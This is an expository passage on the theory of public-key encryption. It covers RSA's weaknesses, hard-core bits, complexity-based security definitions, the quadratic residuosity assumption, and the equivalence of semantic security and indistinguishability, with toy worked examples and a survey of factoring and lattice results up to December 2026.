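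Coppersmith found two more attacks on RSA with e = 3. An attacker who knows more than two thirds of a message can recover the rest, as in Blömer's example of a daily note where only the password changes. If someone sends the same message twice with different random padding, an attacker can recover it when the padding is less than one ninth as long as n, or up to 113 bits for a 1,024-bit modulus. PKCS #1 allows padding as short as 64 bits, although a sender encrypting a short session key would use much more. According to draft guidance from the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, the PKCS #1 scheme has been problematic since 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher published a different attack on it. Later standards replaced it with OAEP, another padding method.

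Unpadded RSA turned up in a widely used product decades after the attacks were public. In *When Textbook RSA is Used to Protect the Privacy of Hundreds of Millions of Users* (2018), Jeffrey Knockel, Thomas Ristenpart and Jedidiah Crandall found that QQ Browser, a mobile browser from the Chinese company Tencent, used textbook RSA to encrypt session keys.

### The last bit of an RSA message

Unlike gˣ mod p, RSA protects the last bit of a random message. Researchers proved that predicting this bit is as hard as recovering the whole message, and cryptographers call such a bit a hard-core bit.

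The proof is easiest to follow for a program that always gets the last bit right. An eavesdropper who has the ciphertext of M can multiply it by the ciphertext of 2 to get the ciphertext of 2M modulo n. If M is less than n/2, the remainder is 2M, which is even. If M is more than n/2, the remainder is 2M − n, which is odd because n is odd. So she can use the last bit of the doubled message to find which half of the range M is in, and she can halve the range again by doubling again.

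With n = 77 and the message 5, this takes seven steps. The eavesdropper can't see the remainders in the second column, but she gets their last bits from the program.

| Multiple of M | Remainder modulo 77 | Last bit | M is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 10 | 0 | 0 and 38.5 |
| 4M | 20 | 0 | 0 and 19.25 |
| 8M | 40 | 0 | 0 and 9.63 |
| 16M | 3 | 1 | 4.81 and 9.63 |
| 32M | 6 | 0 | 4.81 and 7.22 |
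| 64M | 12 | 0 | 4.81 and 6.02 |
| 128M | 24 | 0 | 4.81 and 5.41 |

For a 2,048-bit modulus, she needs about 2,048 steps. If inverting RSA is infeasible, no efficient program can always find the last bit.

Dealing with programs that are sometimes wrong took several more papers, since a single wrong answer sends this search into the wrong half. Goldreich (1985) described the progress in *On the Number of Close-and-Equal Pairs of Bits in a String*. Goldwasser, Micali and Tong proved the result for programs that are wrong no more than about once in k guesses, where k is the number of bits in n. Ben-Or, Chor and Shamir then proved it for any program that is right slightly more than 75% of the time. Their method repeatedly asks the program for the last bits of two related messages, compares them and takes a majority vote. A wrong answer for either message can spoil the comparison, so the program's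 error rate has to be below 25% for the majority to be right.

Vazirani and Vazirani lowered the figure to 74.1% and then to 73.2%, and Goldreich lowered it to 72.5%. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr finally showed that any fixed advantage over guessing is enough, so even a program that is right 51% of the time could be used to invert RSA.

This is a strong result about one bit of a random message. It doesn't protect the last bit of a PIN, because an eavesdropper can find the whole PIN by encrypting all 10,000 possibilities and comparing the results with the ciphertext. Nor does it rule out leaks of other information about the message. Goldreich warned that RSA might be hard to invert and still reveal something valuable, such as some function of half the message's bits. RSA certainly reveals the message's Jacobi symbol and whether the same message has been sent before.

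The result suggests a safe way to send a single bit. Goldwasser and Micali had considered hiding the bit at an agreed position in a random number and encrypting that number, but they objected that a trapdoor function might reveal exactly that bit. Donald Johnson suggested choosing the position at random and recording it in the first seven bits of a 100-bit number. However, a function could reveal those seven bits and one of the others, which would still give an attacker a small advantage.

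With RSA, the sender can avoid this problem by making her bit the last bit of a random number below n. She encrypts an odd number to send a 1 and an even number to send a 0. The ciphertext is almost certain to be different each time, so an eavesdropper can no longer find the message by guessing it and re-encrypting. The Jacobi symbol of the random number still leaks, but it doesn't help the eavesdropper find the last bit. If it did, the eavesdropper could use it to invert RSA.

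## Bounding the adversary with complexity theory

An attacker with enough time can factor any RSA modulus. To define what an attacker can't do, Goldwasser and Micali therefore had to specify how much time the attacker has and how much better than guessing the attacker must do to succeed. They took their answers from complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

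### What Shannon didn't have

Shannon knew that perfect secrecy was impractical for most uses. Later in his 1949 paper, he measured a cipher's practical secrecy by the average work, in man-hours, that an enemy would need to find the key. He suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. But man-hours depend on who is working and with what machines, and he had no general theory for showing that one problem is as laborious as another.

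In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed a measure of feasibility that doesn't depend on the machine. They counted a problem as feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a polynomial in the length of the input. Multiplying two k-digit numbers by the school method takes about k² steps, while trying every k-bit key takes 2ᵏ. Doubling k quadruples the number of steps for multiplication but squares the number for the key search.

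Algorithms that toss coins arrived in the 1970s. In 1977 Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published a test for primes that uses the Jacobi symbol, J(a, n). If n is an odd prime, J(a, n) equals a^((n − 1)/2) modulo n. If n is an odd composite number, the two differ for at least half of the possible values of a. For n = 77 and a = 2, the symbol is −1 but 2³⁸ leaves remainder 25, so 77 isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 11. A composite number has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of passing a hundred rounds with random values of a. Users need tests like this to find primes for their keys, and a definition of security has to allow for attackers who toss coins too.

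Shannon's idea of tying a cipher to a laborious problem became precise with reductions. A reduction turns any program that solves one problem into a program that solves another. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp used reductions to study NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. They showed that some problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2002) describes a reduction as a double-edged sword. If breaking a system is as hard as factoring, then either the system is safe or whoever breaks it has found a fast factoring algorithm, which mathematicians would welcome.

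### How much time, and how much success

The definitions express everything in terms of a number k, the security parameter, which is roughly the key length. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the two secret primes have k bits each, so their product n has about 2k bits.

An **efficient adversary** is any randomized algorithm whose running time stays below some polynomial in k, such as k² or k¹⁰⁰. An adversary like this can break Diffie and Hellman's matrix cipher, because doing so takes only about n³ operations.

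An adversary's **advantage** is its chance of success minus the chance it would have by guessing. If a yes-or-no question has equally likely answers, a program that is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 1%.

An advantage is **negligible** if it eventually drops below 1/P(k) for every polynomial P. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible. It is larger than 1/k¹⁰ when k = 10 but smaller from k = 59 onwards, and it eventually drops below 1/k¹⁰⁰ as well. 1/k¹⁰ is not negligible, even though its values look small.

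Any program that runs in polynomial time counts as efficient, even one that takes k¹⁰⁰ steps. An efficient program that repeatedly calls another efficient program is then still efficient, because adding, multiplying or nesting polynomials gives another polynomial. Goldwasser noted that the definitions would still make sense with another boundary, such as linear time for easy and quadratic time for hard. With that boundary, though, running an easy program k times would be hard, because it would take quadratic time.

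A negligible chance of success also stays negligible when an attack is repeated polynomially many times. Suppose each attack succeeds with negligible probability ν(k), and the adversary makes Q(k) attempts, where Q is a polynomial. The chance that at least one succeeds is at most Q(k) × ν(k). For any polynomial P, the product P × Q is also a polynomial, so for large enough k, ν(k) is below 1/(P(k) × Q(k)) and the total chance is below 1/P(k). The same bound applies to the chance that any part fails in a system of Q(k) parts, each of which fails with probability ν(k).

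By contrast, an adversary with a success rate of 1/P(k) can raise it to at least 1 − e⁻ᵏ by making k × P(k) independent attempts, provided it can tell when one has worked.

The weak point of these definitions is the word "eventually". Goldwasser warned that a function can meet the definition of hard to invert and still be feasible to invert on, say, 512-bit inputs, so nobody can determine a safe key length from the definitions alone.

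### A hard problem that made a weak cipher

An NP-complete problem looks like a good basis for a cipher. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built one on the subset-sum problem, which is to find which numbers on a given list add up to a given total.

In a toy version, the user starts with the secret list 2, 3, 7, 14. Each number is larger than the sum of those before it, so it is easy to find which numbers add up to a given total. To split 23, the user takes the largest number that fits, 14, then 7, then 2. The user disguises the list by multiplying each number by 12 modulo 31, and publishes the result, 24, 5, 22, 13. To encrypt the bits 1011, a sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and gets 59. The user multiplies 59 by 13 modulo 31, which reverses the multiplication by 12, and gets 23. This splits into the first, third and fourth secret numbers, so the bits are 1011.

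In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack that breaks the basic version of this cipher for almost every key. It finds a multiplier and modulus that turn the public list into an easy one, and these don't have to be the user's own. Here, multiplying the public list by 18 modulo 43 gives 2, 4, 9, 19, which is also an easy list. The same operation turns the ciphertext 59 into 30, and since 30 = 19 + 9 + 2, the bits are 1011.

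Shamir's attack broke Merkle and Hellman's cipher without solving the subset-sum problem in general. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases even if no efficient algorithm solves every case, and the cipher's users generated only disguised easy lists. A cipher needs a problem that is hard on nearly all the cases its users generate, which worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee.

Factoring has easy cases as well. Goldwasser pointed out that the product of two random whole numbers is even at least half the time, and an even number is easy to split. Factoring seems hard when both factors are primes of about the same length, so cryptographers use such products.

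### The quadratic residuosity assumption

Goldwasser and Micali assumed that it is hard to tell squares from non-squares modulo a product of two large primes. Let Hₖ be the set of all products of two k-bit primes. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that, for any polynomials P and Q and all sufficiently large k, no circuit with at most Q(k) gates can, for as many as a fraction 1/P(k) of the moduli n in Hₖ, correctly classify every number with Jacobi symbol +1 as a square or non-square modulo n.

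This assumption is weaker than what a cipher needs. A circuit fails for n if it misclassifies even one number modulo n, so an attacker could classify 99% of the numbers correctly without contradicting the assumption. That attacker would still break a cipher that hides bits as squares and non-squares. Goldwasser and Micali closed this gap by proving that, for any given modulus, the problem is either easy for all numbers or hard for almost all of them.

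### Turning a slight edge into near certainty

Suppose a program is slightly better than guessing at telling whether numbers are squares modulo n. It may always be wrong about some particular number q, so running it on q repeatedly doesn't help. Instead, we can run it on random numbers that are squares modulo n exactly when q is.

With the toy modulus 77, the weak program could follow Lehmer's bet that small numbers are more likely to be squares, and output "square" for every number below 39. Nine of the 15 squares are below 39, and so are six of the 15 non-squares with symbol +1. The rule is right for 18 of the 30 numbers, or 60%, so its advantage is 10%. It is wrong about 53, which is a square, and about 6, which isn't. But if you multiply each by a random square, the rule outputs "square" 60% of the time for 53 and only 40% of the time for 6.

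This works because multiplying by a square never changes whether a number is a square, and because the result is evenly spread. If q is a square, then for any square y, exactly one square x satisfies qx = y modulo n, namely y divided by q. Choosing the square x at random therefore makes qx a random square. If q is a non-square with symbol +1, the same division shows that qx is a random non-square with symbol +1.

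Now let the program have advantage ε. Say it outputs "square" for a fraction a of the squares and a fraction b of the non-squares with symbol +1. Its overall success rate is ½a + ½(1 − b). Since this is at least ½ + ε, a must exceed b by at least 2ε. To classify q:

1. Square r random numbers modulo n, run the program on the results, and record how often it outputs "square". This estimates a.
2. Multiply q by r fresh random squares, run the program on those, and record the frequency again.
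3. If the two frequencies differ by less than ε, conclude that q is a square. Otherwise conclude that it isn't.

None of these steps requires the factors of n. Suppose both estimates are within ε/2 of the true values. If q is a square, both are estimates of a, so they differ by less than ε. If q is a non-square, the second is an estimate of b, which is at least 2ε from a, so the estimates differ by more than ε.

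As Goldwasser and Micali state the law of large numbers, an estimate from more than 1/(4δψ²) samples is within ψ of the truth, except with probability δ. For an advantage of 1%, ψ is 0.005, so if δ is also 1%, each estimate takes a million samples. Either estimate could be off, so keeping the combined error probability to 1% takes two million each. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound, reduces the million to about 106,000. The theorem requires only that the number be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, so any advantage of 1/P(k) is enough. An advantage of 2⁻ᵏ would require more than 4ᵏ samples, which no efficient adversary can collect.

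Computer scientists call this a random self-reduction because it reduces any case of a problem to random cases of the same problem. The argument for squares takes about two pages, while the comparable result for the last bit of an RSA message took several papers.

It only works within a single modulus, though. Nobody knows how to turn a question about one modulus into questions about other, random moduli, so Goldwasser and Micali had to assume that nearly all moduli are hard.

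They also had to account for the public key, which includes a non-square with symbol +1, such as the 6 in the toy key. Nobody knows an efficient way to identify such a number without the factors of n, so publishing one might help an attacker. They proved that publishing a randomly chosen one doesn't. Suppose a program could classify numbers when given a suitable non-square as a hint, and a reasonable fraction of the non-squares were suitable. An attacker could then choose random numbers with symbol +1, half of which are non-squares, and try each as the hint. To check a hint, she runs the program on random squares, then picks other random numbers with symbol +1 and runs it on the products of each with random squares. If the program always outputs "square" for the random squares, and never does for the products of one of the other numbers, the hint is good enough. She can then use the random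 self-reduction to classify numbers without the published non-square.

### Why circuits

Theorists often model an algorithm as a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose program handles inputs of every length. Goldwasser and Micali instead used circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length. They chose circuits because the user publishes a key of some length k before the eavesdropper chooses an attack.

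Suppose somebody proved that every polynomial-time program fails once k exceeds a threshold that can differ from program to program. The user still wouldn't know what k to choose, because the eavesdropper could look at the user's key and pick a program with a higher threshold. One such program might contain a table of the factors of every 1,000-bit modulus. No one could build it, but it counts as a single fast program that fails only on longer keys.

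The circuit model measures the difficulty of an attack by the number of gates in the smallest circuit that succeeds against keys of length k. A table built into the circuit now counts toward its size. If the eavesdropper is limited to Q(k) gates, the same threshold on key length applies to every possible attack, although the assumption doesn't give its value. Goldwasser and Micali said that essentially the same proofs would work for randomized polynomial-time Turing machines instead of circuits.

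### The assumptions in December 2026

The quadratic residuosity assumption is still unproved, and nobody has published a way to break it with an ordinary computer. The known way to classify numbers modulo a large n is to factor n, so the evidence for the assumption comes mostly from the difficulty of factoring.

The factoring record rose twice in September 2026. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported that Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, then published the factors of an 896-bit (270-digit) number, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reported that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In 1978, Rivest and colleagues had estimated that factoring a 200-digit number would take 3.8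 billion years.

The jump to today's 2,048-bit keys is much larger. The fastest factoring method in common use, the general number field sieve, takes about exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps to factor N. By this formula, a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as many steps as an 896-bit one, or roughly a trillion GPU-years at Weis's rate. Older 1,024-bit keys have less margin. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures with them.

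AI systems also proved new theorems about factoring in 2026, but these don't speed up attacks. The running time of the number field sieve depends on unproved conjectures. *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization* (Cook, 2026) describes a new algorithm from Google whose running time has the same form but doesn't depend on conjectures. However, the proof gives a constant of up to 105, compared with 1.923 for the sieve. For a 2,048-bit number, that guarantees an answer within about 10¹⁹²¹ steps, far more than the roughly 10³⁰⁸ needed to divide by every number up to the square root. An attacker can use a fast algorithm without a proof that it is fast, so the sieve remains the greater threat.

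One of these results does concern squares. Yang (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文*, reported that Google's system also found a way to construct quadratic nonresidues without random choices. Random guessing already finds one modulo a prime within a few tries. The result gives no way to tell which numbers with Jacobi symbol +1 are squares modulo n when the factors of n are secret.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of primes that many theorems in this area had assumed, is now proved as well. The proof makes Gary Miller's old primality test unconditional, but Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had already found a polynomial-time test in 2002 that needs neither the hypothesis nor coin tosses. The fastest factoring methods didn't depend on the hypothesis, as Cook noted.

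No one knows whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast algorithm. If P = NP, factoring is easy and the residuosity assumption is false. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't establish the assumption, because factoring might still be easy. Factoring isn't known to be NP-complete, and even an NP-complete problem can be easy on the cases that a cipher uses.

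In October 2026, Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted a related belief about worst cases, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and so did OpenAI. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, used the same technique to improve the bound of about N^(1/5) for factoring without coin tosses. Randomized methods were already faster than N^(1/5). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

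Quantum computers are a more serious problem for the assumption. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors in polynomial time, so the residuosity assumption is false for an adversary with a large enough quantum computer, though no such machine exists. Recht wrote in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) that nobody has used a quantum computer to factor a number above 15, while the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists the record as 21.

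Many systems are therefore moving to ciphers based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor, but Aaronson (2026) explained in *Now It Can Be Told* that the result he had specific information about concerned lattices. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices used in two major encryption and signature standards. For lattices of fixed rank (the number of structured components), it runs in time n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component.

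That is still more than any polynomial, so strictly by the definition no efficient adversary has broken these problems. The attack nonetheless lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. But it is useless at the sizes people use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimated that attacking even the smallest keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The speed-up appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase security by raising the rank, which makes the attack much slower. CIRG advised users to continue moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level that each application can support.

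## Writing the definition: semantic security and indistinguishability

After bounding the adversary's computing power, Goldwasser and Micali still had to specify what the adversary must fail to do. They wanted an eavesdropper to learn nothing about a message from its ciphertext, but the obvious ways to write this down don't work.

The definition has to compare how well the eavesdropper does with the ciphertext and how well she could do without it. It can't forbid her from producing any correct information about the message, because no cipher could meet that requirement. As Lindell (2017) points out in *How To Simulate It*, she may already know that the message is English text. It also can't pick a question about the message and require her chance of answering correctly to be negligible, because some questions are easy to guess. Anyone who tosses a coin will get the last bit of a message right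 half the time, however good the cipher. *Defining security of cryptographic primitives*, a set of lecture slides, includes an exercise on finding the flaw in this second definition.

### The 1982 version

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) defines security using yes-or-no properties of the message that are easy to compute, such as whether it contains an odd number of 1s. Without the ciphertext, an adversary can always give the more likely answer, which is right with some probability p. She has an ε advantage if, given the ciphertext, she is right with probability greater than p + ε. A scheme is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an ε advantage for any such property.

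Suppose a company's daily message to its broker is "buy" on 50% of days, "hold" on 30% and "sell" on 20%. The company therefore trades on 70% of days. An eavesdropper who always guesses that it will trade is right 70% of the time, however strong the cipher is. If she can use the ciphertexts to reach 75%, her advantage is 5 percentage points.

The definition allowed for uneven probabilities like these, but the 1982 proof assumed that all messages were equally likely. It also dealt only with yes-or-no properties, so Goldwasser and Micali needed a separate theorem to show that an adversary couldn't recover whole messages.

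### Three guessing games

In the 1984 paper, Goldwasser and Micali removed these restrictions. They counted f(m) as information about the message m for any function f, including functions with many possible values and functions that no algorithm can compute. If the message is a computer program, for example, f(m) could be whether the program ever stops.

They explained the definition with three games. In each one, somebody draws a message m at random, with probabilities that the adversary knows, and she has to guess f(m):

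1. She gets no ciphertext. Her best strategy is to name the likeliest value of f every time.
2. She gets an encryption of m.
3. She sees the public key, chooses f herself, and then gets an encryption of m.

A scheme is semantically secure if an efficient adversary playing game 3 does no better than she would with the same f and no ciphertext. If f(m) is the broker's whole message, always guessing "buy" is right half the time, so she should not do noticeably better with the ciphertext. Formally, for any polynomials P and Q, the size of the smallest circuit that beats the no-ciphertext score by 1/Q(k) for a fraction 1/P(k) of the keys must grow faster than any polynomial in k.

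The adversary chooses f after seeing the key because a leak can depend on the key. For example, textbook RSA reveals whether a message encrypts to an even number. Under the toy key, the message 4 does, but if the exponent were 13 instead of 7, it would encrypt to 53. Anyone can work out which messages have this property, but only after the user publishes a key.

### The simulator

Textbooks now usually compare two programs. A is the eavesdropper's program, and A′ is a program that never sees the ciphertext. In the version given by Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, a public-key scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient A′ such that, for every probability distribution of the message X, all functions f and h whose outputs aren't too long, every polynomial P and all sufficiently large k,

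Pr[A(pk, E(X), |X|, h(X)) = f(X)] < Pr[A′(|X|, h(X)) = f(X)] + 1/P(k).

Here pk is the public key, E(X) is the ciphertext, |X| is the length of the message, and h(X) is whatever the eavesdropper already knows about the message. Both programs also receive k and try to output f(X).

A′ has to do almost as well as A on every question f, with less information. Lindell describes the usual way to build it. A′ generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs A on the result and outputs whatever A outputs. If A did much better with real ciphertexts than with these fake ones, its success rate could be used to tell encryptions of the message from encryptions of zeros. So if no efficient program can tell them apart, A must do about as well on the fakes. The fakes contain nothing about the message except its length, so A can't learn anything else from the real ciphertexts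 either.

Cryptographers call A′ a simulator because it simulates the arrival of a ciphertext. Researchers later used the same idea to define zero-knowledge proofs.

The simulation fails for textbook RSA. Suppose the message is equally likely to be 2, for "no", or 5, for "yes". A encrypts both numbers with the toy key, compares the results with the ciphertext, and is always right. If A′ gives A an encryption of zero, which is 0, it matches neither 51 nor 47, so A can only guess. No other A′ can be right more than half the time, because without the ciphertext it has no way to tell which message was sent.

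### What each part of the definition does

The definition requires security for every message distribution, so users don't have to check whether their messages are random enough. If it covered only random messages, a scheme could satisfy it and still fail to protect a PIN or a yes-or-no answer.

**Prior knowledge.** An eavesdropper may already have some information h(X) about a message X, for instance because the sender also used the message for another purpose. Both programs must get this information. If only A had it, no scheme could pass, because h(X) might be exactly what A is trying to find. Goldreich notes that the same schemes would pass even if h revealed nothing about the message. Roughly, this is because the definition already covers every distribution of messages, including the one conditioned on what the eavesdropper knows.

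A scheme that accepts messages of any length can't hide the length completely. If a scheme encrypts each bit as a separate number, then at eight bits per letter "yes" becomes 24 numbers and "no" becomes 16, so A can tell them apart by counting. If A′ didn't get the length, this would count as a break in every scheme that accepts messages of any length. The definition therefore lets the length leak, and a user who wants to hide it has to pad "no" to three letters before encrypting.

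**The function.** Goldreich argues that it is usually hard, and perhaps impossible, to say which partial information about a message would endanger a particular application if it leaked, so a general-purpose scheme has to protect all of it.

Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, thought the definition shouldn't allow every function. They asked what good it would do an adversary to guess f(m) if she couldn't check her guess, and proposed allowing only functions whose values an efficient circuit can verify. In 1982, Goldwasser and Micali had argued that an adversary who understands a message is dangerous even if she can't prove what it is. Poker supports their argument, because a player who guesses her opponent's cards correctly 60% of the time will make money even if she can't check her guesses before she bets.

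This disagreement makes little practical difference. According to Goldreich, the same schemes satisfy the definition even if f must be a yes-or-no function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. Dodis and Ruhl's restriction mainly shortens the proofs.

### Indistinguishability

Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper also defines polynomial security, without using f or message probabilities. The definition splits the adversary into two efficient parts, a message-finder and a line-tapper. The message-finder sees the public key and picks two messages of the same length. The line-tapper gets the key and an encryption of one of the messages, and outputs 0 or 1. The line-tapper distinguishes the messages if it outputs 1 noticeably more often for one than for the other. A scheme is polynomially secure if no efficient message-finder can find two messages that the line-tapper distinguishes, except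 for a negligible fraction of keys.

The message-finder may pick messages that nobody would ever send. The definition allows distinguishable messages to exist, as long as nobody can feasibly find them. For example, a program might encrypt well but send a message unencrypted if it is one of the secret prime factors of n. A line-tapper would easily recognise such a message, but a message-finder would have to factor n to find one.

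The message-finder also needs to see the key before choosing the messages. Another program might send a message unencrypted only if it is identical to the public key. Two messages chosen before the key was generated would almost never match it, so the flaw would go unnoticed. A message-finder that has seen the key can choose it as one of the messages.

Today cryptographers usually present this definition as a game between an adversary and a challenger, who acts as referee:

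1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and gives her the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary's chance of winning is at most ½ plus a negligible amount. This definition is called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. "Chosen-plaintext" means the adversary can get encryptions of any messages she likes, which in a public-key system she can produce herself. She can't ask for decryptions, though stronger definitions allow that.

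Suppose the line-tapper outputs 1 with probability p₀ for m₀ and p₁ for m₁, and the adversary guesses m₁ when it outputs 1 and m₀ otherwise. She wins with probability ½(1 − p₀) + ½p₁ = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀). For example, Lehmer's bet that numbers below 39 are squares modulo 77 gives p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.4, so it wins 60% of the time against a scheme that encrypts one bit as a square or a non-square.

### Playing against textbook RSA

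With n = 77 and e = 7, suppose the adversary picks m₀ = 2 and m₁ = 5, and the challenger gives her 47. She encrypts 5 with the public key, gets 47 and answers m₁. If the challenger had given her 51, it wouldn't have matched, and she would have answered m₀. She needs only one encryption to win every time.

The same strategy beats every deterministic public-key scheme, no matter how long the key is, so any public-key scheme that meets the definition must use randomness when it encrypts.

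Randomness alone isn't enough, though. If the sender attached a random number to each RSA ciphertext, the same message would look different every time, but the adversary could ignore the number and win as before.

### Why have two definitions?

Semantic security describes what a user wants, which is that the ciphertext doesn't help an eavesdropper. It is hard to work with directly because a proof has to cover every function, message distribution and possible success rate. *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013), a post on Lipton's blog, points out that the indistinguishability game removes all of these. The adversary's success rate without the ciphertext is always one half, and the proof doesn't have to construct an A′.

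The game also makes it easy to show that a scheme is insecure, since two messages and a test that tells their encryptions apart are enough. Its rules are generous to the adversary, who knows that the message is one of only two, knows both in full, and has to find out just one bit. The game is therefore less narrow than it might look, given that real eavesdroppers don't get to choose what people send.

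The two definitions are equivalent if both let the adversary make her choices at the same stage. Cryptographers can therefore prove that a scheme is secure in the indistinguishability game and promise users semantic security.

### Shannon's secrecy with a time limit

Goldwasser and Micali described semantic security as a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with polynomially bounded resources. A public-key scheme can't have perfect secrecy, because an enemy with unlimited time can always work out the message. Semantic security requires only that an efficient adversary learn nothing new from the ciphertext.

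In exchange, the key can be much shorter than the messages. Goldreich requires every encryption scheme to handle messages longer than its key. This excludes the one-time pad, a perfectly secret cipher that uses up one random key bit for each message bit.

In *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, Yao (1982) brought the time limit into information theory by studying only the information that a feasible computation can extract. Shannon had measured information by the number of bits needed to communicate it. In Yao's version, a cipher is secure if having the ciphertext doesn't let two parties with limited computing power communicate the message in fewer bits.

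A random four-digit PIN, for example, takes about 13.3 bits to communicate. If the receiver already has a textbook RSA encryption of it, the sender doesn't need to send anything more, because the receiver can try all 10,000 PINs. With a secure scheme, the sender still needs to send about 13.3 bits. Shannon's measure would give zero in both cases, since it doesn't account for the time the receiver needs to work out the PIN. Dodis and Ruhl credit Micali, Charles Rackoff and Bob Sloan with proving that Yao's definition is equivalent to the other two.

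## Proving the two definitions equivalent

Users want semantic security, but cryptographers usually prove indistinguishability. This is justified only if every scheme with indistinguishable encryptions is also semantically secure. The converse matters too, because it means that no semantically secure scheme fails the indistinguishability test.

### From indistinguishability to semantic security

The proof turns any attack on semantic security into a way to win the indistinguishability game. If no efficient adversary can win the game, no such attack exists.

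Suppose the company that sends its broker a daily order to buy, hold or sell pads "buy" to four characters so all three messages have the same length. Without the ciphertext, an eavesdropper does best by always guessing "buy", which is right half the time. Suppose she has a program that reads the ciphertext and guesses right 54% of the time. To find out where the extra 4 percentage points come from, she also runs it on encryptions of a dummy message, 0000.

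| Message | How often the company sends it | Program gives this answer when the message is real | Program gives this answer on the dummy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 50% | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| hold | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| sell | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

An encryption of 0000 contains no information about the day's message, so the program's answers on the dummy are guesses and can't be right more than 50% of the time. Here they are right 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% = 45% of the time. Switching to the dummy therefore lowers the program's accuracy by 9 percentage points on average, so the drop must be at least 9 points for some message, and for "sell" it is 20.

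The eavesdropper can now play the indistinguishability game with "sell" and 0000 as her two messages. She wins 60% of the time by running the program on the ciphertext and answering "sell" if the program outputs "sell" and 0000 otherwise.

The same steps work for any function f of the message. Let p be the probability of the most likely value of f, and suppose the program guesses f(m) with probability p + ε when given an encryption of m. When given an encryption of the dummy instead, it is right with probability at most p. So for some message m, the program is more likely to output f(m) on an encryption of m than on an encryption of the dummy, by at least ε. The test runs the program and checks whether it outputs f(m). Because f(m) is a fixed string for that m, the test can store it even if no algorithm can compute f in general. *Private-Key Encryption* (Vadhan and Rosen, 2006) gives a three-line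 version of this proof for shared-key ciphers, with any fixed message as the dummy.

### Finding the two messages

This argument shows that a revealing message exists. Under the 1984 definition, though, the message-finder has to find one after seeing the public key, and different keys may have different revealing messages. Goldwasser and Micali solved this with a search:

1. Draw a message μ from the company's distribution, to serve as the dummy.
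2. Draw another message, encrypt both many times, and run the eavesdropper's program on all the ciphertexts.
3. Look for an answer v that the program gives noticeably more often for one message than for the other. If there isn't one, keep μ and go back to step 2.
4. Give the two messages to a line-tapper that outputs 1 whenever the program's answer is v.

A message is revealing if the program gives some answer to it at least ε/10 more or less often than it does to μ. The search is fast because such messages can't be too rare. The program treats all other messages almost like μ, so they can raise its score at most ε/10 above blind guessing. The rest of its ε advantage must come from revealing messages. Goldwasser and Micali proved that revealing messages have a total probability of more than ε/10, so the search should need at most about 10/ε draws. Allowing for sampling errors, the line-tapper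 has a gap of more than ε/20.

For the broker, ε is 4 points, so the proof guarantees a gap of only 0.2 points after at most about 250 draws. The program in the table achieves a much larger gap. Losing a factor of 20 doesn't affect the theorem, because if ε is at least 1/Q(k) for some polynomial Q, then ε/20 is at least 1/(20Q(k)), which isn't negligible either.

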